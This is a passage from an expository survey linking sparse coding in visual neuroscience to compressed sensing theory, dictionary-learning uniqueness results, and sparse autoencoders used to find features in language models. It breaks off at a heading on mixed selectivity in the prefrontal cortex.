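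Independent component analysis (ICA) finds linear filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied it to natural scenes and also found edge filters. Foldiak and Endres note that sparse coding and ICA are formally equivalent under certain conditions. In the standard case, there are as many atoms as dimensions and no reconstruction error, so each patch has only one possible code, which a fixed matrix can compute.

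Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009) objected that existing ICA models did not fully explain how neurons could carry out the computation. In their own network, neurons follow simple local rules to adjust their own properties and inhibit their neighbours. It also learned Gabor-like filters from natural images, and it solved Földiák's problem of the lines. Olshausen and Field had welcomed the first replications as support for sparse coding. The fact that different procedures learn similar filters is good evidence that the filters suit natural images, but it also means that the filters are nearly useless for deciding which procedure the cortex follows.

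The overcomplete case is a better test because its code behaves differently from a bank of filters. A unit that responded linearly would react to any patch resembling its atom, whereas in the example above the second unit stays silent because a better-matching unit already accounts for the patch. Olshausen and Field argued in 1997 that such departures from linearity might explain the weak non-linearities that physiologists had observed in simple cells, which is at least a prediction about the mechanism. Their model did not cover cells selective for the direction of movement, or the strongly non-linear responses at later stages of the visual pathway.

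Two decades later, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*. They are sympathetic to the theory but report recent findings that activity in V1 may be less sparse than neuroscientists had thought, even though V1 still codes stimuli efficiently. They also warn that a brain area with few active neurons does not necessarily implement sparse coding.

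The word "sparse" causes some of the confusion because it has two meanings. Foldiak and Endres separate population sparseness, in which few units are active on any one input, from lifetime sparseness, in which each unit is active on few inputs. If all hundred units in a population fire together on the same 1% of inputs, each unit has high lifetime sparseness, but the population is not sparse on those inputs. A penalty on individual units therefore needs a second requirement, such as accurate reconstruction, to keep them from all responding to the same inputs.

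Patrik Hoyer objected that coefficients in Olshausen and Field's 1996 model can be negative, although a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. The model's input also mixes positive and negative values, while V1 receives them through separate ON and OFF channels. Beyeler and colleagues repeat this criticism. Hoyer required both the input and the code to be non-negative, so that atoms could no longer cancel each other, and obtained a closer match to receptive fields in V1. Sparse autoencoders for language models commonly use a ReLU to keep their latents, the hidden units that stand for candidate features, non-negative as well.

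### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding is slow to use, since every new patch requires its own search for the best coefficients. An autoencoder replaces the search with a trained network. An encoder computes the code in one pass, for example as

a = ReLU(Mx + c),

where M is a matrix of learned weights and c a list of learned offsets, and a decoder reconstructs the patch as the weighted sum of atoms used above. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together on the same kind of cost, reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Such one-pass inference is called amortised, and its speed comes at some cost in accuracy when atoms overlap.

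Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, working with Yann LeCun and others, trained encoders and decoders with a sparsifying step between them in 2006 and 2007. In the same years, Honglak Lee, Andrew Ng and their colleagues at Stanford sped up sparse coding and then stacked two sparse layers. The second layer learned corners and junctions, which they compared with cells in V2, the next visual area after V1. Ng's 2011 course notes included the sparse autoencoder as a student exercise. In 2013, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey simplified the sparse autoencoder with the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the k largest hidden activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

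These designs enforce different kinds of sparseness. Ng's notes describe a penalty on any hidden unit whose average activation over the training data differs from a small target such as 0.05, which enforces lifetime sparseness. Makhzani and Frey enforce population sparseness by allowing each input to activate at most k units. With 1,000 hidden units and k = 50, the average unit is active on at most 5% of inputs, but a few units could still be active on every input and many others on none.

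Barez and colleagues trace the autoencoders now used in interpretability directly to the work of Olshausen and Field, the overcomplete dictionaries of Michael Lewicki and Sejnowski, Lee's 2006 work, and Ng's notes. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) find relatively few changes since "the original recipe from decades ago", an encoder and a decoder trained with a fixed sparsity penalty on the hidden layer.

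### Neurons as the code, neurons as the data

Olshausen and Field compared the sparse code with neurons' activity. As Elhage and colleagues noted, interpretability researchers kept the method but used neurons' activity as the data to be encoded.

| | Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | brightness of m pixels | activations of m neurons, h |
| Atom | a small picture | a candidate feature direction |
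| Code | activity of n neurons | strengths of n candidate features |

In the notation of h = Wf, the activation vector h takes the place of the patch x, the learned atoms estimate the columns of W, and the learned code estimates f. The equations are the same, but the results have to be checked differently. Physiologists had measured simple cells long before 1996, so Olshausen and Field could compare their atoms with independently measured receptive fields. Nobody has a recording of f in a language model to compare with the learned code. The atoms are also lists of numbers attached to neurons, so a researcher can't look at one and see an edge. To guess what an atom means, the researcher has to look at the inputs that activate it, or change its strength and watch what the network does.

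The reversal also changes the reason for expecting sparsity. In Barlow's account, many neurons are available for a sparse code, about 500 in V1 for each fibre of the optic nerve. Under superposition there are fewer neurons than features, so neural activity can look dense even when very few features are active, and a sparse code appears only after the mixed features are separated.

Neuroscientists have begun to treat the activity of biological neurons as mixed data too. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL, a method that a Harvard team fitted to recordings from animals. DUNL models a neuron's activity over time as a sum of differently shaped responses to events. The sparse code records when each event occurred and how strong the response was. The encoder is a network whose layers copy the steps of a sparse coding algorithm.

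In dopamine neurons, the method separated two signals that a single cell combines, one for how noticeable a stimulus was and one for how valuable it was. It can separate signals within one neuron because it uses the timing of the neuron's activity, whereas a sparse autoencoder on a language model needs the pattern of activity across many neurons.

Ba says that sparse autoencoders became popular for language models after the team's work. The article on DUNL appeared in *Neuron* in March 2025, after the first language-model results, so the claim depends on the several years of research at Harvard that preceded the article. DUNL and sparse autoencoders both descend from sparse coding. They also share the difficulty that a person usually has to label the extracted components, about which Ba asks, "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?"

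## Compressed sensing and the cost of reading features back

Olshausen and Field's algorithm had to find the atoms and the codes together. Compressed sensing is the theory of the easier case where W is known and only the code must be found. In 2006 David Donoho, and separately Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, showed that a few measurements can determine a long vector exactly if most of its entries are zero, and that an efficient algorithm can then find it. In a medical scanner, for example, f describes the image, W describes how the scanner combines parts of the image, and h is the list of m readings. The theory gives the smallest m from which a decoder that knows W can recover f.

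### When only one sparse code fits

Suppose two different codes, f and g, each have at most k active features and produce the same h. Then W(f − g) = 0. Since f − g has at most 2k nonzero entries, some group of 2k or fewer feature directions is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, is zero. If W has no such group, each activation vector has at most one k-sparse code. The spark of W is the size of its smallest linearly dependent group of columns, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2k.

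Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Any two are independent but all three add to zero, so the spark is 3 and the condition holds only for k = 1. If all three features are active at equal strength, h is zero, as it is when none is active. The two features that share one neuron fail the condition even for k = 1, because h = −0.3 could mean f₂ = 0.3 or f₁ = −0.3. The ReLU readout works there only because strengths cannot be negative, which the spark condition does not require.

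Random directions almost always have the largest possible spark, m + 1, so 100 dimensions are enough to determine any 50 active features out of a million. But an exhaustive search for the code would have to check more than 10²³⁵ sets of 50 features. The condition also allows two very different codes to produce almost identical activation vectors, so a small amount of noise could lead a decoder to the wrong code.

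### Basis pursuit and restricted isometry

Basis pursuit avoids the search. Among all codes with Wf = h, it picks the one with the smallest total |f₁| + … + |fₙ|, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming. Take three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that only the third feature is active, at strength 1. Then h = (0.6, 0.8), and every code that fits has the form

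f = (0.6(1 − t), 0.8(1 − t), t).

Between t = 0 and t = 1 the total is 1.4 − 0.4t, and outside that range it is larger than 1. The minimum is at t = 1, so basis pursuit returns the correct code, (0, 0, 1). Minimising the sum of squares instead gives t = 1/2 and the code (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), with all three features active. Basis pursuit would also return (0, 0, 1) if the true code were (0.6, 0.8, 0), because two active features are too many for two dimensions. When the data are noisy, the decoder can allow some reconstruction error and add it to the total, which gives the function that Olshausen and Field minimised when they tried the penalty |u|.

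Candès and Tao introduced a condition on W under which basis pursuit always succeeds. The restricted isometry constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖²

holds for every vector z with at most k nonzero entries, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. If δₖ is small, W treats sparse vectors almost as if its columns were perpendicular. The useful case is the difference between two k-sparse codes, which has up to 2k nonzero entries. A small δ₂ₖ means that codes far apart produce activation vectors far apart, so a little noise does little damage. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites Candès's result that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code, and does so stably, if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

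Random matrices satisfy the condition with high probability once m is a large enough multiple of k log(n/k). Testing whether a particular matrix satisfies it is NP-hard in general, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), so an efficient test that works for every matrix is unlikely to exist.

### How many dimensions recovery takes

The k log(n/k) bound comes from counting. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose k active features out of n is roughly k log(n/k), and the measurements must contain at least that much information. With unlimited precision, a single measurement could contain it, so the bound applies only if recovery must tolerate small errors. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that recovery with any fixed matrix requires at least a constant times k log(n/k) measurements if the error must stay within a constant factor of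 that of the best k-sparse approximation. According to the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), this holds even for a decoder with unlimited computing power.

For a million features with 50 active, k ln(n/k) is about 495. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's formula for their coarse-coded memories also multiplies k by a logarithm, and it gives about 2,500 units for the same numbers and a 1% risk of a ghost.

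Compressed sensing also locates the boundary between success and failure precisely. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, describe each problem by two ratios, m/n and k/m. For large random matrices, a curve in the plane of these ratios separates problems where basis pursuit recovers almost every code from those where it almost always fails. According to *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity* (2024), later work confirmed their conjectures and suggested that different kinds of random projection behave alike. When codes are very sparse, the boundary lies near m = 2k ln(n/m), or about 720 dimensions for a million features with 50 active.

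### Coherence and the Welch bound

Since checking restricted isometry directly is so hard, engineers often use a quantity that they can compute. The mutual coherence μ of a matrix is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its columns. For columns of length 1, Gershgorin's circle theorem gives

δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ.

Low coherence therefore guarantees restricted isometry, which guarantees that basis pursuit succeeds. But Lloyd Welch's 1974 bound limits how low the coherence can go.

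The bound follows from the n by n table of inner products between directions, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them differ from zero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal n/m each. The squares therefore add up to at least n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the overlaps, spread over n(n − 1) entries. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so

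μ² ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

When n is much larger than m, this makes μ at least about 1/√m. The guarantee applies only when (2k − 1)μ is below 0.41, so it can't cover a k much larger than √m, even with directions spread as far apart as possible.

With a million features in 10,000 dimensions, the Welch bound is about 0.01, and perfectly spread directions would guarantee recovery for k up to 21. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.07, which guarantees recovery only for k up to 3. Yet with random directions, basis pursuit recovers nearly every code with up to about a thousand active features. The coherence guarantee is correct but extremely pessimistic because it adds up the overlaps as if none of them cancelled, as *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) explains.

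That diagnosis was incomplete. For years, the only explicitly constructed matrices known for certain to pass √m relied on cancellation, and they raised the exponent only from 1/2 to about 1/2 + 8 × 10⁻⁸. Kümmerle and Mixon (2026), in *Explicit restricted isometries with $k=m^{2/3-o(1)}$*, reached an exponent of 2/3 without using cancellation. They deliberately gave up low coherence, letting some pairs of columns overlap far more than the Welch bound requires and the rest far less, and chose the columns so that no small group contains many of the heavily overlapping pairs. They also proved that no argument based only on the sizes of the overlaps can go beyond 2/3, whereas random matrices reach an exponent of 1. The limit near √m therefore applies to guarantees that consider only the largest overlap between any two columns.

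### One linear map or an optimisation for every input

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each input, but a layer of a network can only take weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and apply a simple function such as a ReLU to each. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how much extra width this restriction requires. They separate two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that h is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the second is that a weighted sum of the entries of h gives back each feature. The second claim requires a readout vector vᵢ for each feature whose inner product with h is within ε of fᵢ for every code with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1.

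One solution uses the feature directions themselves as readout vectors. If the coherence is below ε/k, the interference from k active features adds up to less than ε. Random directions reach a coherence of μ once the width m is of order (log n)/μ², so for a fixed ε, m of order k² log n is enough.

They also prove that no choice of directions and readouts can do much better, because the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). The proof starts from the table of inner products between every readout vector and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries are close to 1 and its rank is at most m. Noga Alon had shown that such a table must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of about n/4k features, so large entries must appear throughout the table. A counting theorem about graphs then shows that some readout overlaps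 by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, and when k of those features are active together, their interference exceeds ε.

This lower bound holds only if ε is greater than √5 · k^(3/2)/√n. For a million features with 50 active, that is 0.79, so the theorem covers only readouts too inaccurate to be useful. Garg and colleagues prove a separate theorem for features that are either on or off, which requires only that the weighted sum exceed a threshold exactly when the feature is on. In that case, the same width is necessary whenever k is below √n, which is 1,000 here. Adding a constant offset and a ReLU cannot lower the requirement, because they don't change the order in which a readout ranks its inputs.

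Ignoring constant factors, the linear readout needs k² ln n dimensions, or about 34,500, compared with 495 for sparse optimisation. The lower bound for linear readout, (k²/ln k) ln(n/k), is about 6,300. Including the constants widens the gap. For a 99% chance of reading every feature to within 0.5, which is just enough to tell 0 from 1, the random construction needs about 645,000 dimensions. With a million features, that leaves hardly any superposition.

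Those figures are for a readout that works for every possible set of 50 features. Vompa fixed one set and asked how likely randomly chosen directions are to cause trouble. The 50 interfering terms then have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is typically about √k times the size of one term instead of k times. A width of

m = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/P)

is enough, where P is the accepted probability that any of the n readings is off by more than ε. With ε = 0.5 and P = 1%, that is about 7,600 dimensions.

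| Decoder | Width grows as | Before constants | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, typical set of features | k ln(n/k) | 495 | about 720 |
| One linear map, a given set | k ln n | 691 | about 7,600 |
| One linear map, every set | k² ln n | 34,500 | about 645,000 |

So the number of dimensions must grow quadratically only if the guarantee has to cover every set of active features. For a typical set, the linear map's disadvantage is its lower accuracy. Its error shrinks only as 1/√m, so reading the strengths to within 0.1 instead of 0.5 raises the required dimensions from 7,600 to about 190,000, whereas basis pursuit recovers the strengths exactly if there is no noise.

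### The bound borrowed for toy models

In the toy models of 2022, each feature is zero with probability S, so a typical input has k = (1 − S)n active features. Elhage and colleagues put this into k log(n/k) and obtained

m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S)),

where Ω means "at least of the order of". They read it as information: −log(1 − S) is the surprise of finding a given feature active, and n(1 − S) is the number of active features to expect.

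The number of features n can grow exponentially with m if k is fixed, but only in proportion to m if S is fixed, because each added feature then also adds to the number active.

| Each feature active on | Features per dimension, before constants |
|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 4 |
| 1% of inputs | 22 |
| 0.1% of inputs | 145 |
| 0.005% of inputs (50 in a million) | 2,019 |

Elhage and colleagues called the linear limit good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. But the limit rises steeply with sparsity, which they hoped was only an artefact of the proof.

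Their proof turns the toy model into a compressed sensing algorithm. The algorithm runs the model, keeps the k largest outputs, and solves for the strengths at which those k features alone reproduce h exactly. If the model's outputs are accurate enough, this recovers the code, so the lower bound of Do Ba and colleagues applies.

Elhage and colleagues listed several reasons why the theory fits their model imperfectly. The model reads features back with one linear map and a ReLU, which is much weaker than an optimisation algorithm. Lower bounds still apply, because whatever limits the stronger method also limits the weaker one. Their sparsity is a probability, whereas the theory fixes the number of active features, though with many independent features the number stays close to its average. Some of their features also matter more than others, so the model is less accurate on the unimportant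 ones. The model also learns W, and often ignores many inputs to make the rest easier to recover.

The theorem assumes that W has the restricted isometry property, which the toy models can violate. A feature that the model ignores violates it because its direction has length zero. A pair of opposite directions also does, because the two features cancel when they are equally active, and such pairs are among the first arrangements that the toy models learn as features become sparser. The theorem also requires the model to recover every k-sparse input with a small error, whereas training only minimises the average error. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how capacity grows with sparsity, but not a proven limit on what these models do. Elhage and colleagues also noticed that their models undergo phase changes, as compressed sensing does, but could not connect the two.

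### What a trained network need not satisfy

In compressed sensing, a designer chooses W, often at random, whereas a network learns W during training and may give related features similar directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", where the overlap can even help because the two usually occur together, but it becomes a problem with "Christmas in July". Because δ₂ₖ is at least as large as the coherence of unit-length directions, a single pair with a cosine above 0.41 voids the guarantee for basis pursuit, even if the other million features are perfectly spread. Recovery may still work on almost every input.

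Similar feature directions also don't rule out a linear readout. With feature directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6, the readout vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Garg and colleagues extend this to many features by adding one long shared vector to all the feature directions and another, almost perpendicular to it, to all the readout vectors. The feature directions are then all nearly parallel, but the readouts still work. A linear readout depends on the overlap between readout vectors and feature directions, so measuring only the angles between feature directions doesn't show whether later layers can read the features.

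Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, treats a trained sparse autoencoder as a compressed sensing problem in which the learned atoms serve as W. In one setting, with 512 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and 64 active latents, even perfectly spread atoms would have a coherence guarantee only for k up to 5. Mendoza-Smith proves a different guarantee for atoms that each use only a few neurons, but says that this guarantee motivates the design and doesn't certify the experiments.

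Compressed sensing algorithms can still be useful without a certificate. Mendoza-Smith replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best matches the activation vector, refits the strengths of all the atoms chosen so far, subtracts their contribution, and repeats on what is left. This reconstructs the activations more accurately than the trained encoder, which shows that some of the error comes from computing the code in a single step.

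A standard sparse autoencoder's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple function, so it has the limits of linear readouts. Vompa points out that transformers, the networks behind language models, can in principle decode iteratively over several layers, so they could store features more densely than such an encoder can read them. Language models may not do this, and a network may not need to recover its features at all. Garg and colleagues note that a layer has only as many readouts as neurons, so it cannot extract a million features one by one, and it may use h directly to compute something else.

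The theorems also assume that h = Wf is exact or nearly exact, with a small k on every input. In a language model the equation is at best an approximation, and k may vary a great deal from word to word. Most importantly, the theorems assume that the decoder has W. A network's later layers learn their weights together with the directions they read, so in effect they have what they need from W. A researcher studying the activations from outside can run any algorithm, but has to estimate W first.

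## Recovering a sparse code through an unknown compression

Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010), in *Deciphering subsampled data*, asked how a brain region could interpret signals from a distant region when nothing in the signals indicates how the sending region mixed them. A researcher who studies a network from outside has the same problem. Genes guide growing axons only roughly, so the receiving region can't have the wiring pattern built in. The connecting bundle also often has far fewer axons than the sending region has neurons, so it has to compress the activity it carries.

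They proposed that the receiving region doesn't need to know the compression. If the sender's activity is sparse in some dictionary, the receiver can run ordinary sparse coding on the compressed signals, and the codes it learns will match the sender's. They called this adaptive compressive sampling, and it might explain the result of an experiment from the 1980s. Physiologists redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn animals to the auditory thalamus, and cells there and in the auditory cortex came to respond to visual stimuli much as cells in the visual cortex do.

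### Edges behind a random matrix

Write the sender's activity as x = Ψf, where Ψ is a dictionary and f is a k-sparse code. The axons carry h = Φx, where Φ is a matrix with fewer rows than columns. The receiver therefore gets

h = ΦΨf = Wf, with W = ΦΨ,

which is the equation for superposition whenever f has more entries than h.

In blind compressed sensing, as Gleichman and Eldar posed it, the decoder knows Φ but not Ψ and has to reconstruct x. This is impossible in general because Φ discards information. For example, if Φ records only the sum of two pixels, an atom that lights up the first pixel produces the same measurement as one that lights up the second. Isely and colleagues tried to recover only the sparse code, not Ψ or x, and found that they could do so without knowing Φ or Ψ.

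Their test used image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A random Gaussian matrix compressed each patch from 256 values to 128, and the learning algorithm received only the compressed version. The algorithm was essentially Olshausen and Field's with the penalty |u|.

They first made artificial patches by adding up eight randomly chosen atoms from a known dictionary Ψ. The atoms were single pixels in one version, the cosine waves used in image compression in another, and edge-like patterns that sparse coding had learned from photographs in the third. After training, they took 10,000 uncompressed patches and computed the matrix R that best reconstructs each patch x from its learned code a, so that x ≈ Ra. If the learned code equals the true code f, then x = Ψf = Ψa, and the best R is Ψ itself. Physiologists map a neuron's receptive field in a similar way, by correlating its responses with many stimuli.

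In all three versions, R closely resembled the original dictionary with its atoms in a different order. For the wave patterns, 95.4% of the learned codes used exactly the eight atoms that had produced the patch, and all of them did once the researchers discarded small coefficients. The problem was fairly easy by the standards of compressed sensing. With eight of 256 atoms active, k ln(n/k) is only about 28, and the algorithm had 128 measurements.

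On noiseless patches, a decoder given the true dictionary was far more accurate than one without it, limited only by the computer's numerical precision. Surprisingly, with noise added, the two performed almost identically over a wide range of noise levels. The true dictionary helped again only when the noise was very strong.

Natural photographs are a harder case because they are only approximately sparse. A figure in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) shows that a dictionary learned from compressed photographs looks like random noise. Each of an atom's 128 entries is a random mixture of 256 pixels, so no edge is visible in the atom. Correlating the learned codes with the original patches still recovers the familiar edge-like patterns. Hillar and Sommer concluded that visible structure in a dictionary should not be the only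 test of whether learning has succeeded. Interpretability researchers likewise label a latent by the texts that activate it, but they have no uncompressed version of the activations to check against.

Isely and colleagues also chained three regions together, each sending a compressed code to the next, and the edge-like patterns persisted through the last one. Their hypothesis predicts that neurons with long-range axons fire less sparsely than neurons with only local connections. Whether the brain does anything like this remains uncertain. *A compressed sensing perspective of hippocampal function* (Petrantonakis and Poirazi, 2014) bases a theory of memory on compressed sensing but calls its implementation in neural tissue "an elusive proposition".

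Hillar and Sommer describe another application, in which the data were neural recordings. Electrodes in a rat's hippocampus pick up a mixture of signals from many cells, each tuned to a different place. Sparse dictionary learning split this mixture into components that each corresponded to one place and together covered the rat's whole environment. Neuroscientists had largely regarded the mixture as uninformative about the rat's location.

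### When any sparse code must be the right one

Isely and colleagues stated theorems to support their method but postponed the details. Hillar and Sommer then proved a general result, which assumes that W satisfies the spark condition from compressed sensing, so that each activation vector has at most one k-sparse code, and that the data contain enough samples of suitable kinds. Under these assumptions, any dictionary with the same number of atoms that reproduces all the data exactly with k-sparse codes equals W, up to the order and scale of its columns. Its codes also equal the original codes, up to the corresponding reordering and rescaling. No method can recover the original order and scale, because changing them together in the dictionary and the codes leaves the data unchanged.

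The theorem is indifferent to the learning algorithm. Whatever method finds a dictionary and codes that meet these conditions has found the original ones.

For k = 1 the proof is short. Take n samples, each with a single feature active at strength 1, so that the samples are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ. The spark condition here means that no direction is zero and no two are parallel. Suppose that another dictionary, with atoms d₁ to dₙ, also reproduces each sample using one atom. Then each feature i has some atom, numbered π(i), and a coefficient cᵢ such that

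wᵢ = cᵢ d_π(i).

No cᵢ can be zero, because wᵢ would then be zero. Two features can't use the same atom, because their directions would both be multiples of it and therefore parallel. So the n features use all n atoms, and every atom is a rescaled feature direction. The codes must also match, because any 1-sparse code in the new dictionary translates into a 1-sparse code in W for the same activation vector, and the spark condition allows only one such code.

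The two features that share one neuron fail this condition because their directions are opposite. But if coefficients can't be negative, as in a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU, the proof for k = 1 also works for opposite directions, because positive multiples of an atom all point the same way.

For larger k, the proof works with planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of single directions. When k = 2, all samples in which features 1 and 2 are active lie in the plane spanned by w₁ and w₂. With enough samples from that plane, the other dictionary must also contain two atoms that span it, and the same holds for the plane of w₁ and w₃. These planes meet only along the direction of feature 1, so the other dictionary must have an atom along that line. Hillar and Sommer extend this argument to any k by going down one dimension at a time.

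### The price in samples

The data must include enough samples from each set of k features to determine its plane. Let C be the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The other dictionary might represent samples from one plane using any of C sets of atoms. Among k · C samples from the same plane, at least k must therefore share a set, and these determine the plane. Covering all C planes this way takes k · C² samples, though random codes need far fewer.

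| Guarantee | Samples | For n = 100, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One list of codes that works for every W satisfying the condition | k · C² | about 78 billion |
| A given W, with k + 1 random codes for each set of k features | (k + 1) · C | 646,800 |
| A given W, with sets also drawn at random and a 1% risk of failure | (k + 1) · C/0.01 | about 65 million |

For a million features with 50 active, C is 10²³⁵, the same number that rules out an exhaustive search for the code, so no dataset could meet the condition. These numbers of samples are sufficient, but no one has shown that they are necessary. In the 2010 experiment, the algorithm recovered the codes for the wave patterns even though (k + 1) · C is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, far more patches than any computer could have processed. Hillar and Sommer acknowledge that experiments seem to need much less data than their bounds, and leave open how far the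 bounds can be lowered.

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein had proved a uniqueness theorem in 2006, also with (k + 1) · C samples. They assumed that the competing dictionary satisfies the spark condition too, that every code has exactly k active entries, and that the competing codes use every set of k atoms at least k + 1 times. Their theorem does not rule out a less regular dictionary that fits the data equally well. Hillar and Sommer removed all conditions on the competitor except those on its size and the sparsity of its codes.

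Knowing that the dictionary is unique doesn't tell us how to find it. Sparse coding can get stuck, and Hillar and Sommer set aside the question of convergence. Computer scientists answered it for narrower cases. In 2012, Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright gave an efficient algorithm for random sparse codes and square dictionaries, which have as many atoms as dimensions. They also showed that on the order of n log n samples are enough to determine the solution. That is far fewer than a bound based on counting sets of features requires, but a square dictionary has no superposition.

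In 2014, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra extended efficient learning to overcomplete dictionaries whose atoms overlap little, as long as the number of active features stays below roughly √m. In 2015, they and Tengyu Ma showed that alternating methods like Olshausen and Field's also succeed under such conditions if they start close enough to the right dictionary. Coherence guarantees for basis pursuit have the same limit near √m.

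### What carries over to a trained network

A sparse autoencoder applied to a language model has the same task as the receiving brain region. The problem has the same form, and so does the argument that a sparse enough code must be the original one if it reproduces the data exactly. But the argument's premises are much less secure for the language model.

Exact reconstruction is the easiest premise to check, and sparse autoencoders don't meet it because they accept some reconstruction error in exchange for sparsity. Hillar and Sommer proved no result for approximate reconstruction, but they suspected that a version of their theorem holds for noisy data, because experiments with noise had succeeded. They left this to future work.

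The theorem compares dictionaries of equal size, but the number of features is also unknown. A dictionary with one atom too many can contain the direction for "is written in French" twice, with one copy used for French legal documents and the other for all other French text. It reproduces the data just as well, with equally sparse codes. So even with perfect data and a perfect algorithm, an autoencoder that is too wide can split a feature in two.

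Recovery also requires features to appear in enough different combinations. If features 1 and 2 are only ever active together, at varying strengths, any two independent directions in their plane give an equally sparse code, and no amount of data is enough to identify which two the network uses. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee assumes samples of every combination of k features, but most combinations of topics, names and grammatical forms never occur in real text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a small language model. With that many features, the guarantee needs (k + 1) · C samples, which is about 25 million for k = 2 and 46 billion for k = 3. Even if every combination had occurred, there would have been too little data for the guarantee to hold with three active features.

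Bricken and colleagues also worried that an iterative dictionary learning method might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself cannot access, a concern the theorem can't settle. This was part of the reason they chose the sparse autoencoder, which they describe as a weak method, after trying several classic ones. The problem doesn't arise in Isely and colleagues' theory, because the brain region that learns the code also uses it. But a researcher who recovers f from a network's activations has shown only that the information is there.

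### Who cited whom

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues called the search for feature directions a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem. They didn't cite Isely, Hillar, Sommer or Aharon. The closest work they cited was a 2012 review by Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky, for the hypothesis that brain areas compress sparse codes to send them over long distances. Because their toy networks could compute with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues added their own suggestion that a brain region may not need to decompress its input fully before using it.

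Bricken and colleagues called the problem "mathematically identical" to dictionary learning. They discuss earlier work on sparse coding of word vectors and of transformers, but not adaptive compressive sampling or the uniqueness theorem. The missing citations don't prove that they were unaware of this work. But most likely both groups borrowed sparse coding from the same tradition, and interpretability researchers separately arrived at the idea of using it to undo an unknown compression of neural activity.

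Klindt and colleagues do cite Hillar and Sommer, though not the 2010 experiment, and use the uniqueness theorem as part of a larger argument. *From superposition to sparse codes* first addresses why h = Wf should hold at all. A 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger, Klindt and others gives conditions under which a network trained to classify its inputs must represent the underlying variables linearly, however complicated the process that turned those variables into images. The uniqueness theorem then justifies using sparse coding to separate the variables. Because nobody knows the true variables of real data, Klindt and colleagues propose to check the result by measuring how interpretable the recovered features are, assuming that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several.

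They illustrate linearity with an image network. Its activation vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for pictures of each object alone. The same held in ten further examples, but not for the pixels themselves.

Reizinger's theorem doesn't yet cover sparse codes in superposition. It assumes that the network has reached the best possible training loss and has as many dimensions as there are underlying variables, in which case there is no superposition and no need for an overcomplete dictionary. It also assumes that the variables are dense and lie on a sphere, whereas sparse coding needs sparse ones. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. The interpretability check also has a weakness, because people's judgments of similarity depend on context. For example, the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android" is "android" to someone thinking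 of fruit but "orange" to someone thinking of operating systems.

Klindt and colleagues also discuss why sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, even though the theorem implies a unique answer. They suspect the encoder is the cause. Klindt, Charles O'Neill and Alim Gumran had proved that a linear map followed by a simple non-linearity can't recover sparse codes as well as compressed sensing allows, and found that encoders with an extra layer recovered them better. The encoder may well be part of the explanation, but the theorem guarantees a unique answer only with exact reconstruction, the right number of atoms and a wide enough range of combinations, so two autoencoders could learn different features even if their encoders were perfect.

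## Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Dictionary learning tries to separate the mixed signals in neural activity, but neuroscientists who study the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for following rules and making decisions, have argued that the mixing is itself useful. Many neurons there respond to combinations of things that matter in a task, such as an object on a screen and the rule currently in force. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, call this mixed selectivity. They point out that a demanding task engages about 40% of the prefrontal neurons that experimenters sample at random, so if each neuron had only one function, a monkey could learn two or three such tasks before running out of neurons.

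### Exclusive-or with three neurons

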